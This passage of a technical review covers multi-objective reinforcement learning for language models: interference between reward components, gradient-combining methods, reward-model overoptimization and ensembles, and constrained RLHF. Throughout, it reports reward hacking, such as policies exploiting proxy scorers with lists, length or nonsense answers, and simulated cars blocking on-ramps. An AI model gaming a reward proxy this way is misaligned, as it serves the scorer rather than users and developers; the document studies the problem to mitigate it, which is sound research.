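| Nothing (starting model) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
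| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

Accuracy fell by 0.059 from its peak when it was the only reward and by 0.141 when all three rewards were used, so more than half of the larger fall came from combining them. Conciseness is probably the main cause, since the accuracy-only run reached high clarity without a clarity reward. The conciseness reward also never settles at an acceptable length, because the average that answers must beat falls as they get shorter.

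Shortening did more damage on other tasks. When the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model learned to write Python programs under equal weights, its programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. In news summarization, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and coverage, the share of the reference summary that they reproduced, fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Their faithfulness score rose because it measured the share of a summary's words that matched the reference, which can be high even when the summary has only four words.

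Accuracy also fell on three larger models, from 0.67 to 0.51 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, from 0.74 to 0.51 on an 8-billion-parameter Ministral, and from 0.50 to 0.38 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Interference was rare on the Qwen3 models. On the 1.7-billion-parameter version, eight of the ten methods improved all three components, and only the fixed weighted sum caused interference. On the 8-billion-parameter version, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.31 to 0.80, while answers shrank from about 1,900 tokens to 650. The pattern was nearly the same with GRPO, where 21 of 30 runs showed interference, all but one of them on Qwen2.5.

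These results establish that interference is common with written rules, one of which rewards ever shorter answers. They are weaker evidence about separately trained reward models, because the only trained scorer in the experiments was a toxicity classifier. It gave the starting model 0.999 out of 1 for harmlessness, which left almost nothing to lose or gain.

### Declines that the covariance did not predict

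The covariance law correctly indicated that helpfulness might fall on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Helpfulness, measured by word count up to 150 words, had a negative covariance with the composite on 42% of training prompts. It ended 0.04 below its starting value, while the score for following instructions rose by 0.19. The decline was small, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs.

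The law failed to predict the larger declines. On MATH-500, the covariance between accuracy and the composite was negative on almost no prompts, yet accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36. In programming, the covariance for passing the tests was positive on average, and the fraction of prompts where it was negative rounded to 0.000. In summarization, the covariance for coverage was negative on only 1.9% of prompts. The law also erred in the opposite direction on a safety dataset, where the helpfulness score rose from 0.390 to 0.717 although its average covariance was slightly below zero.

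Lu and Jiang attribute the missed declines to the law being local, since it describes only one small step. That can't be the whole explanation. If every step were small and every covariance positive, the component would rise at each step and could not fall overall. The actual updates must have differed from the ideal step in the derivation. They have a finite size, use a sample of outputs, and change parameters that all prompts share, whereas the derivation lets the policy change separately for each prompt. A model could learn to write short answers on easy problems, where every attempt is correct regardless of length, and then write short answers to hard problems that need more working. The covariance within each prompt would not reflect this effect across prompts.

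Their own proposal for why some models escape uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, a property that helps training reach a maximum:

½ ‖∇V‖² ≥ μ (V* − V)

V is the average composite score, V* is its highest possible value, and ∇V is the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises V fastest. If μ is positive, the gradient can be close to zero only when V is close to V*. Lu and Jiang derive a value of μ that is larger when the policy already gives the best output a high probability, that output has a high score, and the gradients from its separate tokens reinforce one another. If μ is small, training might stall at a solution that satisfies only the easy components.

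This explanation remains untested, because calculating the quantities in the formula for a modern language model would take too much computation. A positive μ is also hard to achieve. For a 500-token answer, it requires the policy to give one exact text a probability above about 8%, even when every other term has its most favorable value. A stall would explain why accuracy stops rising, but not why it falls from a peak. Lu and Jiang also acknowledge that V can keep rising under a favorable μ while one component declines.

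### COVER

Lu and Jiang also turned the covariance into a way to adjust weights during training. Their method, COVER (covariance-floor enforced reweighting), measures the covariance between each component and the advantage that training applies to the same outputs, after any clipping by the algorithm. It keeps a moving average c̄_m for each component and compares it with a target c*_m:

log w_m ← log w_m + κ · max(0, c*_m − c̄_m)

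The constant κ sets how fast the weight changes. The weight rises while the covariance is below the target and otherwise stays the same. With a positive target, the weight starts rising before the covariance becomes negative. COVER needs no separate gradient for each component, so it adds little computation.

The results for the Qwen2.5 base model on MATH-500 depend heavily on the target for accuracy.

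| Target | Accuracy's final share of the weights | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 118 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 189 |

The moving average for accuracy usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16, and targets within that range did not help. Targets of 0.20 and above did help, but the average never reached them, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. It was steadily shifting weight to accuracy more than responding to warnings. A developer who already knows that accuracy matters most could raise that weight steadily without measuring covariances. On IFEval, Lu and Jiang compared COVER with weights fixed at COVER's own averages. COVER scored higher for following instructions (0.714 compared with 0.676) but lower for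 helpfulness (0.729 compared with 0.764).

In programming, COVER reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090 but made conciseness somewhat worse. In summarization, it did not prevent the fall in coverage. Coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, while its share of the total weight rose only from 33% to 35%. By the end its share was 68%, but coverage finished at 0.053, about the same as with fixed weights. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, but a target of 0.20 gave 0.276, with large differences between runs.

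A low covariance can also mean that a component has almost no room to improve. If nearly every output earns the reward, its variance and its covariance with any other component are close to zero. On the safety dataset, COVER raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, until it made up 71% of the total, although the harmlessness score had been 0.999 from the start. Methods that reduce the weight on mastered rewards would lower it instead. To decide whether to raise or lower a component's weight, a developer needs to look at its score as well as its covariance.

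### Resolving conflicts between gradients

Another family of methods computes a separate gradient for each component and adjusts the gradients before adding them. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two components, a small step in direction d changes the first component by an amount proportional to g₁ · d. When d = g₁ + g₂, this dot product equals ‖g₁‖² + g₁ · g₂. The formula resembles the covariance law, with dot products in place of covariances. The first component falls only if the gradients oppose each other enough to make g₁ · g₂ less than −‖g₁‖².

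*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced PCGrad, which treats two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. It then removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

Suppose g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their sum, (2, 1), raises the first reward component at a rate of 6 and lowers the second at a rate of 1. PCGrad changes the gradients to (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 1), whose sum raises the first at a rate of 4.5 and the second at a rate of 1. PCGrad doesn't change gradients that don't conflict. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its proof of convergence covers only two tasks with convex losses. The paper proposes CAGrad, which searches near the average gradient for the direction that most improves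 the task that would improve least.

The older multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Unless that average is zero, following it improves every component. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that MGDA improves all components at the same rate, which holds back those with more room to improve. If two perpendicular gradients have lengths of 1 and 3, MGDA gives 90% of the weight to the shorter one, which often belongs to a component that training has nearly maximized. This may be part of the reason MGDA did worst in Lu and Jiang's tests on the Qwen2.5 base model, where accuracy fell by 0.42 from its peak.

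Li and colleagues corrected the imbalance by dividing each gradient by its length before applying MGDA. They tested the method, GAPO, on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with trained scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness, using only the last layer's gradients to save memory.

| Training on PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
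| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 |

Here training on either trained reward alone drove the other far below its starting value, yet both could rise together.

Conflict can also come directly from the preference data. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on pairs of summaries without a separate reward model. In 60% of the pairs, the summary that people judged better was also longer, so quality and conciseness favored different summaries. CAGrad, which corrects the training update when objectives conflict, tended to overcorrect toward the less important objective. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it could give the second objective most of the correction. Chen and colleagues capped each objective's share of the correction at its chosen weight, which improved both objectives in that test.

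These methods can help only if the gradients conflict, which is rare in some cases. Lu and Jiang found that the cosines between gradients on MATH-500 were mostly nonnegative and approached zero during training. PCGrad would therefore have changed little, even though accuracy was falling on the Qwen2.5 models. Small conflicts could still go unnoticed when the gradients are noisy and their average cosine is near zero.

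Fang, Zhao and colleagues (*ORPG*, 2026) also found few gradient conflicts when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with two reward models, one for usefulness and one for harmlessness. Their method removes conflicts as PCGrad does, but also rebalances gradients that agree. A gradient nine times as long as another normally contributes nine times as much to the sum. ORPG moves that ratio part of the way toward three to one, and moves it further when the gradients point in more similar directions.

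| Way of combining the gradients | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| PCGrad | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| CAGrad | 5.183 | 6.626 |
| Rebalancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Rebalancing and removing conflicts (ORPG) | 5.589 | 6.904 |

The PCGrad runs had no conflicts, so their small lead over the plain sum must be variation between runs. Almost all of ORPG's gain came from rebalancing, which suggests that one reward was crowding out the other rather than opposing it.

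When one component matters more, ORPG leaves its gradient intact and removes only the part of the other component's gradient that opposes it. In a mathematics test that put correctness first, accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points over the starting model while answers became 19% shorter. GRPO and GDPO produced much shorter answers but lost accuracy. ORPG also compared lengths only among correct answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how it treats gradients. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) applies a similar priority to the kind of feedback involved in the GPT-4o update. It restricts updates from likes, dislikes and clicks to directions that interfere little with accuracy and completeness.

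Rewards can conflict on individual outputs even when their average gradients align. *GD²PO*, which drops outputs whose rewards give conflicting advantages, found that conflicts persisted throughout training on helpfulness and safety. In tool calling, they faded early for some models and peaked later for others. *GPDPO* (2026) uses pairs of outputs that the rewards rank the same way to recover some of the information this filtering discards. In one run, its correctness reward averaged 1.63 over the last 50 steps, compared with 1.42 for GRPO and 1.40 for GD²PO, and conflicts also declined faster.

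## Overoptimization of a composite reward

When components interfere, a developer can see one component's score fall. A composite reward can also fail while every component's score rises, because each component measures its intended quality imperfectly and training favors outputs that the components score too highly. Researchers first measured this kind of overoptimization with a single reward model.

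### One reward model

Tracking real quality throughout training would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models and used the gold model's score as the reference score.

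They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the starting model's score set to 0, the reference score followed these curves:

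Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors cancel the gains. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best n is about 1,400. Doubling β lowers it to about 12 and halves the gain at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted results accurately at n = 60,000.

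Larger reward models and more preference data both improved reference scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this comparison covered only two policy sizes. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve quality at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

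According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), policies trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way to policies trained with one. Retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows the deterioration, but each round helps less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared policies of the same size trained with these direct methods and found little or no relation between how accurately a policy's implied reward picked the preferred answer and how good the policy's own answers were.

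Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the gain in real quality from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K is at most

σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of real quality, and p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. They tested the predicted dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the prediction fitted closely. Data therefore has sharply diminishing returns, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about a quarter. Moving the policy further than log(pM) risks overoptimization without raising the limit.

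Real quality doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which it can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. Ordinary noise, for example, never produces a fall. Suppose a reward is real quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the real share of any increase in reward is then

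Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, so more optimization still helps. The declines in the experiments must therefore have come from errors with a different pattern.

### Correlations that break under optimization

One such pattern is an error that is rare in the starting model's outputs but becomes common during training. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases a definition of reward hacking on this possibility. In its definition, a reward is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive on the behavior of a chosen starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy did.

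The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount on behavior that the starting policy rarely or never produces. In one of the paper's simulations, self-driving cars on a highway earned reward for the average speed of traffic. When the cars drove like humans, higher average speeds were correlated with shorter journeys. After training, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely.

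A small invented example shows how the correlation can break down. Suppose that on 99.9% of a model's answers, the reward model's scores and real quality are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The other 0.1% are nonsense answers that the reward model scores at 4 and whose real quality is −4. The table shows the effect of the exponential tilt as β falls.

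| 1/β | Share of nonsense | Average reward | Average real quality | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 3% | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 29% | 2.58 | −0.01 | −0.52 |
| 3 | 64% | 3.64 | −1.72 | −0.50 |

The nonsense answers lower the initial correlation only from 0.80 to 0.77, so a developer would probably not notice them. But strong optimization makes them the most common kind of answer.

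Laidlaw and colleagues saw a similar collapse with language models, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting policy earned a true reward of 16.37, which fell to 9.16 after training on the proxy without a penalty. Training with the best KL penalty gave 16.81, and a penalty based on another measure of distance, the χ² divergence, gave 16.94. The χ² penalty rises much more steeply than a KL penalty when the policy favors outputs that the starting model would almost never produce.

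They also proved a lower limit on how much the true reward improves. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived the exact worst case. If both rewards are in units of their standard deviations on the starting policy's outputs, and training raises the proxy by g, then the true reward changes by at least

r g − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − g² )

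The first term is the gain that the correlation predicts. The second is the largest drop that training could cause in the part of the true reward uncorrelated with the proxy. If r is 0.8 and the proxy's scores are normally distributed, the guaranteed improvement under the exponential tilt reaches zero when the proxy has risen by about 1.3 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of only 0.9. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of nearly 6. The true reward may well keep improving beyond 0.9, but the initial correlation no longer guarantees it.

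The same formula applies to any two scores, so the second can be another component instead of the true reward. A correlation of 0.8 between helpfulness and correctness before training therefore guarantees little about how closely they will move together after much optimization. Weights that a developer corrected using the initial matrix Σ may be wrong later in the same run.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) observed such a change in *Helping or Herding?* among reward models meant to measure the same quality. They trained a summarization policy against one reward model, sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps, and compared how different reward models ranked them. All the reward models had learned from the same human preferences, but their rankings agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The coding and mathematics experiments showed that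 correlations between written rules can also shift during training.

### Averaging several models of one quality

If separately trained models make different mistakes, a developer can train several for the same quality and average their scores. This is an ensemble, and its members are supposed to overlap. Suppose each of K models has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average then has variance

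σ² ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/K )

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20% of a single model's. If the errors correlate at 0.6, the variance falls only to 68%, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 60%. In Gao and colleagues' noise model, when a single reward model's error variance equals the variance of quality, the real gain from optimizing against it is 50% of the apparent gain. Averaging five such models raises that share to 60% if their errors correlate at 0.6, and to 83% if the errors are independent.

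*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) derives a similar ceiling on accuracy when choosing the correct one of two answers. In its formula, if a single model is right 84% of the time, five models with a correlation of 0.6 are right 89% of the time, and an unlimited number reach only 90%. Five uncorrelated models would be right 99% of the time.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that looking for answers on which the models disagree doesn't detect the errors that remain after averaging. The average disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their mean, is σ²(1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K. For five models with a correlation of 0.6, that is 32% of σ², which is exactly the part of the error that averaging removes, while the remaining 68% doesn't appear as disagreement.

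They also prove that no statistic computed from the scores alone can identify an error that every model shares. If five models all add one point for a confident tone, their scores match those of five accurate models judging answers that really are one point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human ratings.

Afrin and Shihab estimated that averaging a panel of four real judges was worth about 1.5 independent judges, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. They measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge's scores would appear as error shared by the whole panel, so the panel could be worth more than 1.5 independent judges. In a separate test, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. Choosing by their average score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than using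 the judges individually. No more elaborate rule for combining the scores clearly beat the plain average, but the small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test had little power to detect differences between the rules.

### What ensembles did in training

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' setup with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five reward models, fine-tuned from the same pretrained network on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the order of the data and the initial values of the output layer. In some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

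The ensembles combined their members' scores in one of three ways: the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for variance among members. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final reference score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimizing against the mean still led to overoptimization, but optimizing against the other two did not.

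In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality. Ensembles of four and five members did about equally well in most cases.

To test a more diverse set of reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. They fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they made different choices more than half the time.

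The team then compared ensembles of five reward models that shared a pretraining run with ensembles of five from different runs. They tested the largest reward models using best-of-n sampling on summaries of Reddit posts, and used an even larger reward model, trained on the same preferences, to determine which summaries won.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Wins against the starting model |
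|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Varying the pretraining seed more than doubled the benefit of averaging. In reinforcement learning, the more diverse ensembles also had the fewest cases where the reward rose while the evaluator's score fell. Scores from a separate language model that had not seen the preference data showed more overoptimization than the evaluator's scores did. The evaluator had probably learned some of the same errors as the models it was judging.

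Even the diverse ensembles shared several flaws. An assistant trained for helpfulness wrote about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summarizers trained for quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied more from the original posts. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so averaging couldn't prevent them.

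Coste and colleagues may have gotten more favorable results partly because of where their errors came from. They reversed labels at random, and random mistakes don't consistently favor any kind of output that a policy could learn to exploit. They also measured true quality with their gold model, so any bias it had learned from people counted as quality instead of error. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose setup is closer to ordinary practice, used human preferences and identified the flaws by examining the outputs.

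Later methods reduce the computing resources that ensembles need by sharing more of the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) mentions one design in which several output heads share a body. It also mentions a comparison in which such heads protected less well against reward hacking than LoRA ensembles, where each member has its own small set of trained adjustments inside the network. This fits the other evidence that members need to differ in how they represent an answer as well as in how they score it.

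### How Moskovitz and colleagues located proxy points

The components of a composite reward measure different qualities, unlike the members of an ensemble, and each can stop tracking real quality at a different point. If a developer stops training when the first component reaches that point, the others may still have room to improve. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with two rewards. It defines a reward's proxy point as the value beyond which raising that reward lowers real quality.

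They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. Given part of a conversation, the model wrote the next line. One reward was METEOR, which scores how closely the model's line matches the line a person actually wrote, based on matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The other reward used a trained classifier that labels the intention of a line, such as informing or asking a question. This reward was 1 if the model's line had the same intention as the person's and 0 otherwise.

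The reference score combined six other automatic measures. Three (BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2) compared the text with the person's line, and three measured variety and length. The team rescaled each measure from 0 to 1, averaged each set of three, then averaged the two results.

To find the separate proxy points, they trained on METEOR alone and on intent alone, with five random seeds each and no KL penalty. In both cases the reference score rose and then fell. They took each reward's value at the peak of the reference score as its proxy point.

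Next, they used the same runs to estimate the best combination of the two rewards. Every measurement gave an intent score, a METEOR score and a reference score, so they plotted the reference score as a surface over the other two. They fitted a degree-10 polynomial to these points and hid the regions with too little data. The surface's highest point differed from the two separate proxy points. In later training they used a joint point of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, and training toward it worked better than training toward the separate points. They concluded that correlation between reward models significantly influences proxy points.

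### Whether correlation moves the proxy points

Correlation could explain why the joint point differs from the separate ones. Suppose two standardized components, a and b, both start at 0, and real quality is

a + b − a²/2 − b²/2

Suppose quality is highest when two reward components, a and b, both equal 1. If they are uncorrelated, training on a alone leaves b at 0, and quality peaks when a reaches 1. If the correlation is 0.5, and each point of a brings half a point of b, quality peaks later, at a = 1.2, because b is only about 0.5 when a passes 1 and its rise still improves quality. In this example, correlation moves the proxy points found in single-reward runs but not the joint one, which stays at a = 1 and b = 1.

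But the same kind of difference can arise without correlation. Suppose too much of both components together lowers quality by 0.5ab, for instance because each adds length.

| Case | Peak of a when training on a alone | Value of a at the joint maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects, no correlation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Separate effects, correlation 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Combined effect, no correlation | 1.0 | 0.67 |

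A difference between the single and joint proxy points therefore can't show that correlation caused it. To test this, the researchers would have needed to vary the correlation and see whether the points moved, but they used the same two rewards throughout.

The joint point is also uncertain. All the data came from training runs that each used a single reward, and none reached the predicted maximum. A polynomial of degree 10 in two variables has 66 coefficients, so the fitted surface can bend a great deal between measurements. Moskovitz and colleagues call their method of hiding sparse regions "purely heuristic". Using the surface also means assuming that two policies with the same intent and METEOR scores have the same quality, even if one was trained on a single reward and the other on both.

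The reference score is another problem. The team chose it so that both rewards would eventually stop improving it, not to model human preferences. METEOR and half of the reference score compare the model's line with the same human-written line, so they overlap by design. The later fall in the reference score could reflect a loss of variety more than a loss of anything a reader would value. The study also didn't test two reward models trained on human preferences, since one reward was a formula and the other a classifier.

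A better experiment would change only how much the components' errors overlap. A researcher could use two gold models, one for helpfulness and one for correctness, to label training pairs for two smaller reward models. In the first version, the researcher would bias some of the labels for both reward models toward longer answers. In the second, the researcher would bias one model's labels toward length and the other's toward lists, adjusting the strength so that each reward model was as accurate as in the first version. The researcher would then train policies on each reward alone and on the sum with many weights. If correlated errors matter, the gold scores should peak at different component values in the two versions. Runs on the sum would also test the joint maximum directly. A second experiment could vary how often good answers are both helpful and correct, since correlation from real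 quality may affect the results differently than correlation from shared errors.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining seeds to change how similar the reward models' errors were. More similar errors led to more overoptimization, but all the reward models in a given ensemble measured the same quality. Afrin and Shihab simulated error correlations from 0 to 0.9, also for a single quality, and did not train a policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng varied the correlation between a proxy and the true reward, not between two components. Olaleye and colleagues note that they did not test whether reward models trained on overlapping data become as strongly correlated as their written rules. None of these studies varied the correlation between rewards for different qualities and then measured where real quality peaked.

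## Constraints in place of fixed weights

With a fixed weight, training keeps rewarding increases in a component's score after the score has passed the proxy point. With a constraint, the developer instead chooses a threshold for the component's average score, and the training algorithm raises or lowers the weight until the score reaches it.

### How a constraint produces a weight

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward to maximize. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. A constrained Markov decision process adds more rewards, numbered 1 to N, each with a threshold θᵢ. If v₀ is the average main reward under policy π and vᵢ is the average of reward i, the problem is to

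maximize v₀(π) subject to vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for every i

The standard method combines the main reward and the constraints in one function, the Lagrangian:

L(π, μ) = v₀(π) + Σ μᵢ (vᵢ(π) − θᵢ), with every μᵢ ≥ 0

Each μᵢ is a Lagrange multiplier, chosen to make L as small as possible for a given policy. If the policy misses a threshold, vᵢ − θᵢ is negative, and raising μᵢ lowers L without limit. If the policy meets every threshold, the minimum L is v₀, reached with all the multipliers at zero. So the policy with the highest minimum L solves the constrained problem, provided that some policy can meet the thresholds.

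Training alternates between two steps. The thresholds don't depend on the policy, so the policy step maximizes v₀ + Σ μᵢvᵢ, an ordinary weighted sum. The multiplier step lowers L. Since L changes by vᵢ − θᵢ for each unit of μᵢ, the update is

μᵢ ← max( 0, μᵢ + η (θᵢ − vᵢ) )

where η is a step size. The weight on a component therefore rises while its average is below the threshold and falls once the average is above it. Lu and Jiang used this rule for the Lagrangian method in their comparison.

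Suppose a model can answer a risky question bluntly or carefully, and the starting model does each half the time. A blunt answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and a careful one scores 1.5 and 1. The developer maximizes helpfulness with a KL penalty of β = 0.25 and requires an average safety score of 0.8, so 80% of answers must be careful. For any fixed multiplier μ on the safety score, the best policy is the starting model exponentially tilted by the weighted sum of the two scores, as Li, Ju and Shroff note in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026). In this example, the share of careful answers is σ((μ − 0.5)/0.25). The table shows three updates to μ with η = 2.

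| Update | Multiplier before | Average safety | Distance from threshold | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.68 below | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.97 | 0.17 above | 1.02 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.09 above | 0.84 |

With the multiplier at 0.84, the average safety score is 0.80. The exact multiplier is 0.85, and a developer who guessed a fixed weight of 0.85 would get the same policy. If the safety score ran from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 8, the multiplier would settle at 0.085 and the policy would not change. A threshold therefore corrects for a component's scale, although the developer would need to adjust the step size.

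A constraint's multiplier ends at zero if the policy meets the constraint with room to spare, and ends up positive only if the policy barely meets it. *CAPO* (2026), which uses the same method to choose prompts for AI agents, relies on this property to shift effort toward the constraints that currently matter.

### Four ways to use proxy points as thresholds

Moskovitz and colleagues used their joint proxy point, 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, to set the thresholds. They compared four formulations, all built on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a separate network to predict the baseline. Three of them needed a main reward or penalty besides the constraints, and for two of these the team used the negative KL divergence from the starting model, which rewards staying close to it.

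| Method | What it maximizes | What it constrains | If one component carries another past its threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Minus the weighted squared distance of the scores from their thresholds | No score directly | A penalty with a fixed weight pulls the score back |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Each score must be at least its threshold | The score's weight falls toward zero, but it can stay too high |
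| All-PPO | A weighted sum of the scores | Each score must be at most its threshold | A penalty pulls the score back and also holds back the other component |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Each score must equal its threshold | The score's weight can turn negative, while the other component's weight rises |

Suppose helpfulness and correctness scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, and the thresholds require helpfulness to rise by 1 standard deviation and correctness by 0.5. The ideal version of μ-PPO gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and correctness a weight of 0. Helpfulness then rises by 1 standard deviation, and because the scores are correlated, correctness rises by 0.8, which exceeds its threshold. ξ-PPO gives them weights of 1.67 and −0.83, and both scores rise exactly to their thresholds.

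Those are the weights the formula Σ⁻¹w gives for target covariances of 1 and 0.5. ξ-PPO can find them without an estimate of the correlation matrix, and it can adjust them if the correlations change during training. But separating the two scores requires a KL divergence 25% higher than μ-PPO needs. All-PPO, with equal weights and a KL penalty of β = 1, would hold correctness at 0.5 but raise helpfulness by only 0.76, because the penalty on correctness also discourages helpful answers.

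If PPO-SAT's squared penalty applies to single answers, it would also slightly favor those with the wrong intent. The intent score of one answer is either 0 or 1, so it can't equal 0.48. The penalty is (1 − 0.48)², or 0.27, for a matching intent but only 0.23 for a mismatch. Constraints on averages avoid this problem.

### Bounded multipliers

Noisy scores can make multipliers unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues limited their range. For two inequality constraints, the advantage that trains the policy is

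A = (2 − m₁ − m₂) A₀ + m₁A₁ + m₂A₂, where mᵢ = σ(μᵢ)

A₀ is the advantage for the main reward, and A₁ and A₂ are the advantages for the constrained components. The logistic function σ keeps each mᵢ between 0 and 1, and the three weights add up to 2. When both components are far below their thresholds, m₁ and m₂ approach 1 and the main reward's weight approaches 0. ξ-PPO replaces σ with the hyperbolic tangent, which ranges from −1 to 1, so that a component above its target can receive a negative weight.

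The team also gave the multipliers' updates very little momentum, because more momentum could keep a multiplier high long after the policy had met the constraint. They measured violations from the rewards actually earned, because the value networks' early estimates were inaccurate.

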